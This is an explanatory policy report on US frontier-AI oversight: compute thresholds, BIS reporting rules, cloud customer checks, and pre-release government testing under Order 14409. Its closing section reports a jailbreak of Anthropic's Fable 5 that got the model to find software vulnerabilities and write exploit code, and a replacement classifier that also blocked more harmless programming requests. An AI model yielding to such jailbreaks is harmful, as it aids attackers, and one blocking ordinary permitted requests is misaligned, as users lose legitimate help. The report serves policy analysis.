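*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the usual defence of compute thresholds, which rests on a series of correlations. Models trained with more compute predict their data better, in a regular pattern known as scaling laws, and better prediction usually brings greater capabilities. A more capable model can help a malicious user do more damage, and more people come to depend on it, so its failures do more harm. All of these correlations are loose. Heim and Koessler concede that some models trained with enormous compute may be harmless, while some small ones could be dangerous, and they call compute an "imperfect proxy for risk".

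They defend the compute threshold only as a first filter. Under their scheme, the regulator looks at models above the line, then uses tests of their capabilities to decide what safeguards they need. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes a similar position and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds. Biden's reporting duty suits this limited use. If the Commerce Department asks for information about a harmless model, the developer loses some staff time, which is much less harmful than a delayed release.

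That argument also suggests a lower threshold than Biden's. When a false alarm does little harm and a missed model may be dangerous, the threshold should err toward catching too many models. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, and it attaches heavier duties to such models, including risk assessment and mitigation. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements on AI, and the three that specify a training-compute threshold for licensing or monitoring put it at 10^22 or 10^25. Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that compute thresholds could burden open-source projects. At 10^26, however, a project would need tens of thousands of advanced chips before it had to report.

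Omaar's other objection, that the thresholds may miss high-performing models, has proved stronger. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5 as OpenAI's leading model in summer 2025. Transformer, citing Epoch, reports that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's pre-training, the large initial run, than for GPT-4.5's. If that is right, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5 is roughly right, OpenAI pre-trained its best model with fewer than 10^26 operations. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the later stage in which developers improve a model's reasoning and behaviour.

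This makes BIS's definition of training more important than it looked in 2024. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They reasoned that scaling laws describe only pre-training, that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that counting it would be impractical because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model many times. They acknowledged that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. But the 1% figure is outdated. By late 2025, according to Transformer, post-training was becoming comparable in cost to pre-training, so a regulator who ignored it could miss a large part of the work.

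BIS included fine-tuning but did not expressly tell developers to add separate runs together. Its threshold applied to "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, so a developer who used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning could have claimed that neither run exceeded it. California's SB 53 closes this gap by counting cumulative compute across initial training and later modifications, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains.

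Capability can also come from compute used after training. A developer can let the model reason longer about each question, or produce many answers and choose the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses extra compute at run time. The ratio is illustrative, but the mechanism is real, and a threshold on training compute does not capture it. Biden's order addressed run-time compute indirectly, although *Beyond Training* classes it as silent on the subject. The order's cluster trigger depended on what the machines could do, whether or not their owner used them for training. The government would therefore have known where large-scale use was possible, but not which models were running there.

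### What compute still has going for it

Despite these gaps, compute has practical advantages that no rival measure shares. Estimating it takes little effort and can be done before training, which gives officials time to ask about security before there are any weights to steal. Developers also have less to gain from staying under the threshold, because training with less compute usually produces a weaker model, though GPT-5 was an exception.

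Outsiders can also check a developer's training compute figure. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm a training run's rough size without seeing the model or its data. Such checks are still mostly hypothetical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing compute rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, so a regulator who wanted to verify them would have to build the system for doing so. Heim and Koessler point out that there is no standard method for measuring training compute, but they think the details are not critical when the largest runs grow about fourfold every year. That is true for most models, but for one like Claude Opus 4, whose plausible compute range extends to both sides of the reporting threshold, the choice of method could decide whether Anthropic has to report.

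### Moving the line

Biden expected the threshold to need adjustment, so he told the Commerce Department to update it regularly. An agency can do this without Congress, but the 10^26 figure was still in place when Trump revoked the order. Deciding whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder than changing it.

Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold. If developers halve the compute needed for a given capability every year, a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 would take only about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026. Its developer would no longer have to report it, even though it would be just as dangerous.

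As computing power gets cheaper, more developers will cross any fixed threshold, including some with modest resources. If tests show that models at that level pose little danger, officials will receive reports they don't need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 operations for similar reasons and to review it periodically. Heim and Koessler add that the right level also depends on how many people want to misuse models and how well society can withstand an attack. The same model is less dangerous if hospital networks are well defended, for example, so training compute alone isn't enough to set the threshold.

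A threshold could instead be set relative to the largest model at the time, so that it rises as models grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest model's training compute would capture a median of about 15 models a year, a number that stays roughly stable through 2028, though with wide uncertainty. That would make the regulator's workload predictable. But a developer's duty to report would depend on how much compute its rivals had used, which they may keep secret. Nor does a model that can help someone build a weapon become safer because another company trains a bigger one. A fixed threshold is therefore better for finding every developer that has reached a dangerous level, though a moving one suits a government that wants to follow the frontier.

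### Measured capability

A trigger based on capability addresses the danger directly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use such thresholds, each tying stronger safeguards to what its models can do, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Trump took this approach with the classified cyber benchmark in Order 14409, under which coverage depends on how well a model can hack, regardless of how much compute was used to train it.

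Capability tests can be run only once a model exists. By then, the developer has already faced the risk that a thief copies the weights or that the model behaves dangerously inside the company, so Heim and Koessler exclude these tests from the first filter. Test results also depend on the tester's skill and on the tools that the model may use, so a model may score low on a task it can do.

A capability trigger covers only the capabilities that somebody measures. A model with ordinary hacking skills that could guide a novice through making a pathogen would not be a covered frontier model under Order 14409. Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was crude, but it did not require officials to predict which danger would arrive first. Order 14409's benchmark is also classified, so a developer may be unable to tell whether its model is covered, whereas any engineer can estimate training compute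 from the number of parameters and training tokens.

Compute thresholds and testing work best in sequence. Officials can use compute to identify the companies they need to talk to, then use testing to find which of those companies' models deserve concern. Heim and Koessler recommend this order. They also suggest combining compute with the number of users, to catch models whose failure would affect many people. Another measure they mention is effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms. It would track capability more closely than a raw count, but officials would first have to agree on how much more efficient training had become.

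### The size of the company

Another option is to identify the companies likely to build a dangerous model, rather than the model itself. Legislators have mostly used revenue to do this. SB 53 reserves its fuller duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A California Assembly committee had earlier proposed a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups.

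Revenue is a weak measure of danger. A new laboratory with wealthy backers can spend billions of dollars on chips before it has many customers, while a retailer with large revenues may train no advanced models. The California Legislature acknowledged the first problem in *California SB 53* (2025), finding that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that additional legislation may then be needed. Officials must also decide whose revenue to attribute to a company. SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates, which could include major investors, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. This makes it harder for a large company to avoid the threshold by placing its most advanced work in a small subsidiary, but it may also subject a startup to the law because of who funds it.

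Spending on research and development (R&D) would be a better basis for the threshold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 finding that final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending. The rest can go into experiments, discarded models and generating data for later training, none of which has to cross 10^26 operations in a single run. A trigger based on a company's total R&D compute over a year would include all of it. It would also work if developers shifted more of their effort from pre-training to post-training, or divided a project into many smaller runs.

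Companies know these totals from their own accounts, and outsiders can roughly check them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity leading developers use for research, training and running their models. But a spending trigger would not show which model to examine, and it would also cover companies that spend heavily on harmless products. The government would therefore have to follow up with questions about individual models.

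If the Defense Production Act remained in force, a president could try to base reporting requirements on a company's total spending without a new statute, because section 705 of the Act does not mention compute. Officials would still need to show why that spending matters to the national defense. The cluster trigger in Order 14110 was similar, since it required a report from anyone who owned enough hardware, even if they had not yet trained anything.

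## What developers and cloud providers had to report, and when

Biden's order asked American developers to report on their own models and computing clusters, and American cloud companies to report on foreign customers who rented enough hardware to train a large model. BIS, which handled both sets of reports, questioned developers once, in January 2024, and proposed one rule for each group that year. Neither proposal appears to have become binding, so most of the duties described below would have applied only if BIS had finalized the rules.

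### Four topics and a list of clusters

When BIS sent developers its mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, it was asking for a single set of answers. The rule it proposed in the Federal Register on 11 September would have made the questioning permanent. A company that had completed the survey would not have had to repeat itself, but it would have had to report every addition or change since then. BIS's questions had to address four topics:

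1. Ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce dual-use foundation models, including how the company protects the training process against sophisticated attackers.
2. Who owns and holds the model's weights, and how the company protects them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
3. The results of red-teaming, together with what the company did about them, such as changes that improved the model's performance on the tests.
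4. Anything else that bears on the model's safety and reliability, or on activities or risks that concern national security.

BIS attributed all four topics to Biden's order, although the order lists only the first three. The fourth, by far the broadest, would have let officials ask about a theft, an accident or a worrying capability that nobody had thought to test for when BIS wrote the rule.

Biden's order separately required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they had never trained a model. BIS's draft regulation instead covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster, so a company could have argued that it did not have to report one it already owned when the rule took effect. BIS's explanation of the rule suggests that it meant to include existing clusters, and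 it could have fixed the wording in the final version.

BIS left the detailed questions out of the proposed regulation and planned to send them to each company after the company filed its first notice. This would have let BIS update the questions as the technology changed, without proposing a new rule each time. But developers had to comment on the proposal without knowing exactly what BIS would ask.

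### One company's calendar

Suppose that BIS's rule had been in force throughout 2025, and that Larkfield, an invented American developer, planned to start a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 August. Companies with qualifying plans would have had to send BIS a notice on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, each covering the next six months. The January notice would have covered plans only up to 15 July, so Larkfield would first have reported the run on 15 April. At that stage, it would only have had to send an email identifying the planned activity.

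Companies had to file notices every three months, each covering the next six months, so BIS would have learned of a run three to six months before it began if the company had planned it that early.

BIS then sends its questions. It had set itself no deadline for this, and in this example they reach Larkfield on 1 May. Larkfield has 30 calendar days, until 31 May, to answer all of them. On 10 June BIS tells Larkfield that its answer about protecting the weights is incomplete. Larkfield must resubmit within 14 days, by 24 June, and BIS can keep returning the answer on the same terms until it is complete. On 1 July BIS asks for a clarification, which is due seven days later, on 8 July, unless BIS grants an extension. When training begins in August, officials know what Larkfield is building and how it intends to protect the weights, and they have had several weeks to raise concerns.

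The quarterly schedule is less useful at the end of the project. Larkfield finishes training on 20 September. Within days, its red team finds that the model can break into well-defended networks without help, but the company releases it anyway on 1 October. Its next notice is due on 15 October, and even if BIS sends questions that day, Larkfield has until 14 November to answer them, more than six weeks after the release. BIS could have asked for test results after the July notice, but those answers would have been due in mid-August, when the model was only partly trained. Larkfield has missed no reporting deadline, because BIS had tied the deadlines to the quarter and would not have required an immediate report of an alarming discovery or an approaching release.

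Very fast training creates another gap. A developer with a cluster the size of the one in New Carlisle could decide on a run after its April notice and finish it well before July. BIS said the quarterly reports would also cover activities that had taken place during the quarter, but the draft regulation's description of what a notice must identify mentioned only planned activities. A final rule would have needed to resolve this discrepancy.

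If Larkfield stops training large models after its October notice, it must still confirm every quarter that it has nothing to report. Its seventh confirmation is due on 15 July 2027, and after that it can stop writing to BIS until it plans another qualifying run or cluster. These emails take almost no effort to send, but they make concealment riskier. A company that says nothing might claim that it misunderstood the rule, but if it knowingly sends a false confirmation, it could be prosecuted under the general federal false-statements law, which carries up to five years in prison.

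### The cost, and who could read the answers

BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. If 15 companies had to report, the top of its range, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or two weeks of one person's time every quarter. In its cloud proposal, the Commerce Department valued a lawyer's time at $157 an hour, including benefits and overheads. At that rate, the 5,000 hours would cost $785,000, or about $52,000 per company. BIS did not break down its estimate, which may be too low for a company that must gather security details from several teams. But even ten times that cost would be a small expense for anyone who can pay for 10^26 operations.

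The estimate probably leaves out the red-teaming itself, which costs far more than writing up the results. BIS asked companies for the results of tests they had conducted but did not require them to conduct any.

Federal agencies need clearance from the White House budget office before they can penalise people for ignoring a form. BIS planned to use its existing clearance for industrial surveys, which would have spared it a separate application. These surveys usually ask about matters such as employment, supply chains and finances, but BIS noted that some include "a few non-standard questions". A question about whether an AI model can copy itself to other computers would have been non-standard.

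Under the DPA's confidentiality rule, the public could have read only the thresholds, the four topics, and the public versions of the comments on the proposal. It might not even have learned which companies had reported.

Legal secrecy does not prevent hacking, however. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and, more than seven months after sending out the survey, asked the public for advice on how to collect and store it. At that point, BIS had not told developers how it would protect a file that combined their security arrangements with lists of their models' most dangerous capabilities.

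BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about storage, the quarterly schedule and the thresholds. Omaar's submission for the Center for Data Innovation focused on the thresholds. BIS would have had to respond to the comments in a final rule, which it never issued.

### What a good report would contain

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out a fuller design for this kind of reporting. The reports are meant to make people aware of new risks, encourage developers to adopt safer practices, and give policymakers enough knowledge of the technology to regulate it sensibly. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of his co-authors were also based. That may help explain their care over commercial secrets, although other co-authors came from universities and policy institutes.

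Biden's executive order named the subjects of the reports without specifying what a report must contain. One proposed scheme sorts the information into three categories and assigns each category to different readers.

| Category | What Kolt and colleagues would have developers report | Who would receive it | Closest match in BIS's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Training methods, data and computing power; upcoming training runs; how people use the model | Government only | Training activities, with no specific item on use |
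| Risks and harms | Results of safety tests inside and outside the company; accidents and near misses; evidence of dangerous capabilities | Government, participating developers and independent experts | Red-team results, with accidents only under "other information" |
| Mitigations | Methods for making the model behave as intended; safeguards against misuse; security standards and staff screening | Government, participating developers and independent experts | Protection of training and weights; measures taken in response to red-teaming |

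On paper, BIS's topics cover much of this. The bigger difference is that Kolt and colleagues would ask for more detail. For biological risks, they would ask how large the testing team was, what skills its members had, whether they had fine-tuned the model or given it specialised tools, and how much the model helps compared with methods that do not use AI. Officials need these details to interpret a reassuring result, because a finding of no serious biological risk means little if the testers were two software engineers who spent an afternoon typing questions. BIS could have put such questions in its letters to companies, but the draft regulation did not require it to.

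Kolt and colleagues warn that some developers may avoid rigorous testing if they must disclose the results of safety tests. Under BIS's proposal, a company that tested its model thoroughly would have had to write a long and possibly embarrassing report, while one that skipped the biological tests could truthfully have said that it had no results. An official could have asked why, but the regulation set no minimum for testing. Requiring certain tests, or having the government conduct them, would have addressed this problem more directly.

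#### Who should receive it

BIS would have been the only named recipient. Kolt and colleagues would share information about risks and mitigations more widely, including with other developers, but only with those who contribute reports. If Larkfield found a way around a common safeguard, its competitors could check their own models for the same weakness. They would not see how Larkfield trained its model, because that information would go only to the government.

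Independent experts would have access to the same safety information as participating developers. They would supply knowledge that officials lack and advise on what the government should ask. A virologist, for instance, might recognise that an apparently harmless laboratory instruction solves the hardest step in making a pathogen.

The DPA was a poor basis for sharing test results between companies. Its confidentiality rule could have required a presidential finding or the company's consent before BIS passed one company's results to its rivals. BIS could have published general lessons that revealed nothing about individual developers, but it did not propose to do so.

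One government agency may not be best placed to assess every report. Kolt and colleagues suggest that cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies might receive the reports in their own fields. BIS gave many reasons for wanting the information but did not explain which other agencies would see it, or how quickly. A report of a serious biological capability would be of limited use if only the officials who normally survey manufacturers saw it.

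#### How to protect the company

Besides leaks, developers worry that an honest report can damage their reputation or become evidence against them in a lawsuit. For a mandatory system, Kolt and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", a rule that protects companies from legal liability arising from their reports. They also suggest removing developers' names from some of the information that goes to competitors and outside experts, although a reader could sometimes guess the developer from the tests described. Officials with adequate security should still receive the names.

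BIS relied on secrecy alone and offered no safe harbor. Secrecy was probably enough to protect trade secrets if BIS's own systems were secure, but it was less reassuring to a lawyer deciding how frankly to describe a failed safety test. Only Congress could have granted immunity, because a president cannot use an executive order to cancel people's right to sue under other laws.

Misreporting is the opposite danger, for which Kolt and colleagues recommend sanctions, possibly supported by regulator-approved auditors. The DPA already penalized willfully withholding information, but BIS proposed no audits, and the draft regulation gave it no routine way to discover that a company had left out an unfavourable test.

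#### What the government does next

Reporting reduces risk only if someone acts on the information. Kolt and colleagues argue that a government recipient must be able to keep secrets, have the technical skill to understand the reports, have the authority and staff to respond, and be independent enough to respond impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. In their example, national security experts who learn of a new cyber or biological capability might propose further tests or stricter controls.

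The Bureau of Industry and Security described general uses for the reports, such as investing in defenses, and in announcing the proposal it also spoke of guarding against "potential abuses that could undermine global security and stability". But it did not specify any finding that would lead to a particular response. If Larkfield had reported in November that its model could break into well-defended networks, the regulation would have required only that the report be complete. The officials who read it would have had to judge whether to contact the power companies or ask Larkfield to restrict access to the model.

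Some of this vagueness was unavoidable, because BIS was using a power to collect information, which did not allow it to order a recall. But it could have committed to forwarding certain test results to named agencies within a few days. That would have needed no new authority over developers, and it would have addressed the weakest part of the design.

### Foreign customers of American clouds

If Larkfield were a French company with no American branch and rented its chips from a cloud company in Virginia, BIS's proposed rule for developers would not have applied to it. The cloud company would have had to report the training run instead, under a separate proposal that began as a measure against hackers.

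On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data or spy on people, then moving to new servers before investigators could catch up. Some rented through foreign resellers who might not keep track of their customers. Trump issued the order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president regulate foreign transactions during a declared national emergency.

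Biden kept the order and in 2023 added the reports on foreign customers who train large models that could assist cyberattacks. He also told Commerce to ensure that foreign resellers of American services verify their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined both presidents' instructions. Commerce published it on 29 January, three days after the bureau sent developers their survey.

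#### Checking who the customer is

The proposal covered "infrastructure as a service", which means renting out computing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software. Commerce interpreted the term broadly to include services that deliver web content from nearby servers or hide a user's location, but excluded companies that only register domain names.

Each provider would have needed a written customer identification program. The provider would have had to collect every prospective customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account, but verify the identities of only foreign customers. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have had to verify the identity of any foreigner who controlled it or owned at least a quarter of it. Providers would have kept the records for two years after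 the account was closed or last used, and reviewed and certified their programs every year.

Foreign resellers would have needed their own programs. An American provider that received evidence that a reseller was not running one would have had to end the relationship within 30 days. The Secretary of Commerce could also have restricted or banned accounts for particular foreign customers, or for customers in countries where many people used American servers for cyberattacks.

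#### Reporting the training run

Cloud providers had 15 days to report a transaction that could result in a foreign person training a covered model, counted from the transaction or from when the provider learned of it. If the French Larkfield signed its contract on 15 April, the cloud company would have had to report it by 30 April. When a foreign reseller made the sale, it had 15 days to inform the American provider, which had to forward the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. Corrections and answers to follow-up questions each had a further 15-day limit. This schedule was more responsive than the quarterly one for American developers because its deadlines ran from the event being reported.

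The provider would have told Commerce who the customer was and how it paid, including credit card numbers or cryptocurrency wallets. It would also have reported the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip. The report would have covered how the weights would be protected and whether any security breach in the previous four years had exposed model weights or source code.

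A cloud company can estimate the total operations from the number of chips and the rental period. It is unlikely to know how its customer guards a finished model or whether somebody stole an earlier one, so it would have had to ask the customer and rely on the answer. It also cannot easily tell whether a customer is training a new model or running an existing one if the customer wants to hide this.

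Commerce defined "knowledge" to include awareness that something was highly probable and deliberate avoidance of the facts, so a provider could not protect itself by refusing to ask what 20,000 chips were for. Commerce also asked for suggestions of "red flags" that would create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a covered model.

Its examples show how broadly the duty could apply. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays part of the investment in cloud credits. The company must report the transaction if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train a covered model. In another, a training project starts below the technical threshold but later crosses it because of changes to the training procedure or new findings about the model. The American company training the model must then report a transaction that was not reportable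 when it signed the contract.

The proposal did not specify how much computing power would bring a model within the rule. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them in the Federal Register. The proposed definition included models that could help with automated attacks, the discovery of software flaws, disinformation, or "social engineering" (tricking people into giving access). Almost any competent language model can write a deceptive email, so the number of training runs providers had to report would have depended on the technical conditions.

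#### Objections to the cloud rule

Commerce had asked for early comments on the identity checks in September 2021, before Biden added the AI duties, and received 21 responses. Many commenters supported record-keeping by providers. Some thought the checks were futile because skilled hackers would evade them. Others expected that American companies would lose business because foreign customers would move to foreign providers if the United States restricted their accounts.

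Commerce's proposal left out foreign subsidiaries of American providers, as commenters had asked. Commenters also wanted to adapt the checks to their own risks, so Commerce let each provider design its own program as long as it met minimum requirements. It decided against requiring national identification numbers after public feedback convinced it that verifying them would be too burdensome. Commenters disagreed about whether to allow exemptions, and Commerce proposed letting providers with strong programs for preventing abuse apply to be excused from the identification rules.

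Cost was the most common concern, and Commerce could not estimate it precisely. It counted about 25 core providers but thought as many as 1,837 companies might be affected if every American telecommunications reseller also resold cloud services. The industry's estimated yearly cost of checking new customers therefore ranged from about $78,000 to $71.5 million. Most of the resellers were small businesses, whereas BIS expected its rule for developers to affect only large technology companies.

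Providers would also have faced much heavier penalties than developers did under the DPA, because IEEPA's penalties are far larger than those in section 705 of the DPA. The maximum civil penalty would have been $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A provider that failed to report a foreign customer's $50 million rental of computing power could have faced a penalty of $100 million. A willful violation could have brought a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A cloud company could have paid thousands of times more for concealing a customer's training run than an American developer would have paid for concealing its own.

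### After January 2025

When Trump revoked Order 14110, he withdrew the instruction to collect regular reports from developers. BIS had proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports but had not finalized it, so no company was yet subject to that requirement. The proposed rule was an obvious candidate for the review that Trump ordered three days later in Order 14179. Because it was not binding, it made little practical difference whether BIS formally withdrew it.

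A later administration could revive most of the text. BIS had cited the DPA, Obama's order delegating DPA powers, and Biden's order as its authority, and the revocation removed only the last. If Congress keeps the DPA in force, Commerce could propose similar reporting requirements under the other two, though it would have to repeat the notice-and-comment process if it changed the rule substantially.

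It is unclear what happened to the survey answers. BIS may still hold them, and the DPA's confidentiality rule would still protect them because it does not depend on Biden's order. They would be of little use for judging current risks, because the companies described the models they had or were planning in early 2024 and have since replaced those models several times. The quarterly updates were supposed to keep the information current.

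The cloud rule's status is more complicated because the rule grew out of two orders. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists it as proposed but not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document. No final version appears to have followed. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the name banks use for similar checks.

Trump has kept the legal basis for the identity checks in place. In March 2026 he extended the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks for another year. The Federal Register notice lists his own Order 13984 among the measures taken under the emergency and marks Biden's Order 14110 as revoked. Commerce could therefore still require American providers to verify their foreign customers. But the instructions to require reports on training runs and foreign resellers came from Order 14110, so Commerce would probably need a new presidential order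 before it could use IEEPA to require those reports.

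## Government testing before release

BIS planned to read developers' accounts of their tests. In Executive Order 14409, Trump told agencies to prepare to examine models directly, but only those that developers choose to share.

### Section 3, step by step

Trump gave the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. They had 60 days and had to consult White House officials and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI.

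According to the Federal Register text, the agencies had to develop a classified process for benchmarking AI models' cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. The actual tasks are secret, but they might include finding software flaws or breaking into a practice network. Officials also had to set the threshold at which a model counts as a covered frontier model. They can share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's result without seeing the test.

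The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting CISA and White House officials. It is somewhat unclear what the phrase covers, because the order's preceding sentence is about setting the threshold, and applying it to a particular model is a separate decision. Iris Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), takes the phrase to cover both. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, highlights that the order chose an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST.

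The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example. An electricity company with early access could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own systems before attackers get an equally capable model.

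In the last clause, Trump ruled out mandatory licensing but left officials' powers under other laws untouched, as Anthropic discovered ten days later.

The order counts the 30 days of government access back from a model's release to partners, but press reports often blur this. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for instance, described a program for sharing models before public release and then mentioned access "for up to 30 days before release". Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer from the previous section, plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. Government testers could start on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. If Larkfield skipped the partner stage, it would be unclear when the 30 days began. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer one weekend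 of access and still be within the terms of the order.

Section 3 has no provision for a bad test result. Trump set no pass mark and did not ask developers to promise to delay release or improve safeguards if testers found something alarming.

### How 90 days became 30

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company gave it only to selected partners, so they could strengthen their defences before the technology became more widely available. Trump's framework has the same partner stage but gives the government access before the partners.

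Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* cites reports that by early May the administration was considering a mandatory review before release, prompted by Mythos. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", which implied a licence, because the Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before a company can sell it. But the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, as Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out.

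*Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, describes two notable differences between the draft order and the signed one. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, while some industry officials had pushed for 14. Trump called off the planned signing, saying that he did not want the government to slow innovation, and on 2 June he signed a version with 30 days. The other change added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult, which gave CAISI's parent department an advisory role but no decision-making power.

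The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. But a longer review could mean that officials test an unfinished version that nobody will use. To give the government a full 90 days before a partner release on 1 September, Larkfield would have had to hand over its model on 3 June, when it might still have been training the model or building the safeguards.

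### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI was testing unreleased models well before Trump signed the order. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI made their own agreements in May 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to match Trump's AI Action Plan. Tom's Hardware counts these five as all the major American frontier developers, leaving out Meta, which later signed the White House accord.

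Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed, according to News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Otherwise testers might mistake a refusal for an inability, since a model that refuses to explain how to attack a water plant may still be able to. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes to study the national security risks of AI.

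The agreements and the framework overlap, but they cover different models and different dangers.

| | CAISI agreements | Framework under Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Begun | 2024; three more companies in May 2026 | Declared final in August 2026 |
| Lead agency | CAISI | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA's director deciding on coverage |
| Dangers tested | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Cyberattacks |
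| Models | Those of the five companies | Any developer's, if above the classified threshold |
| Timing | Before and after public release | Up to 30 days before release to partners |
| Choice of early users | No known role | Government and developer together |

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Outsiders know little about the results. The Congressional Research Service notes that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency about testing. CAISI has since stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why its reports on the safety of certain systems had stopped appearing, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The news agency contrasts this with car safety, where government researchers publish crash-test data. Buyers can then compare cars, and independent engineers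 can look for mistakes in the tests.

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that makes data and tests for AI developers, released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions that it had developed under a partnership with CAISI. The questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same method might produce a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50% accurate, with the best at about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even when they had recognised a question as dual-use. These are Scale's findings, so they don't reveal what CAISI concluded about any particular model.

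Question sets like this one don't suit AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. If an agent has to book a flight, testers who check only the final booking may conclude that it did well, even if it made a serious mistake along the way. In a cyber evaluation, they would also need to check what else the agent accessed or changed while trying to reach its target.

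### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6: testing without a framework

The government did not yet have a settled procedure when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had joined the company in the preceding weeks to red-team Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total.

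Three days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Fable 5 stayed offline for 18 days.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards, for Fable 5. With the right prompt, the model identified a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to weaker models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several of them found the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code.

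Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. All of this comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale. But if its comparison with the weaker models is correct, the government withdrew Fable 5 over something that attackers could already do with other tools. A finding about one model is hard to interpret unless testers also know what the alternatives can do.

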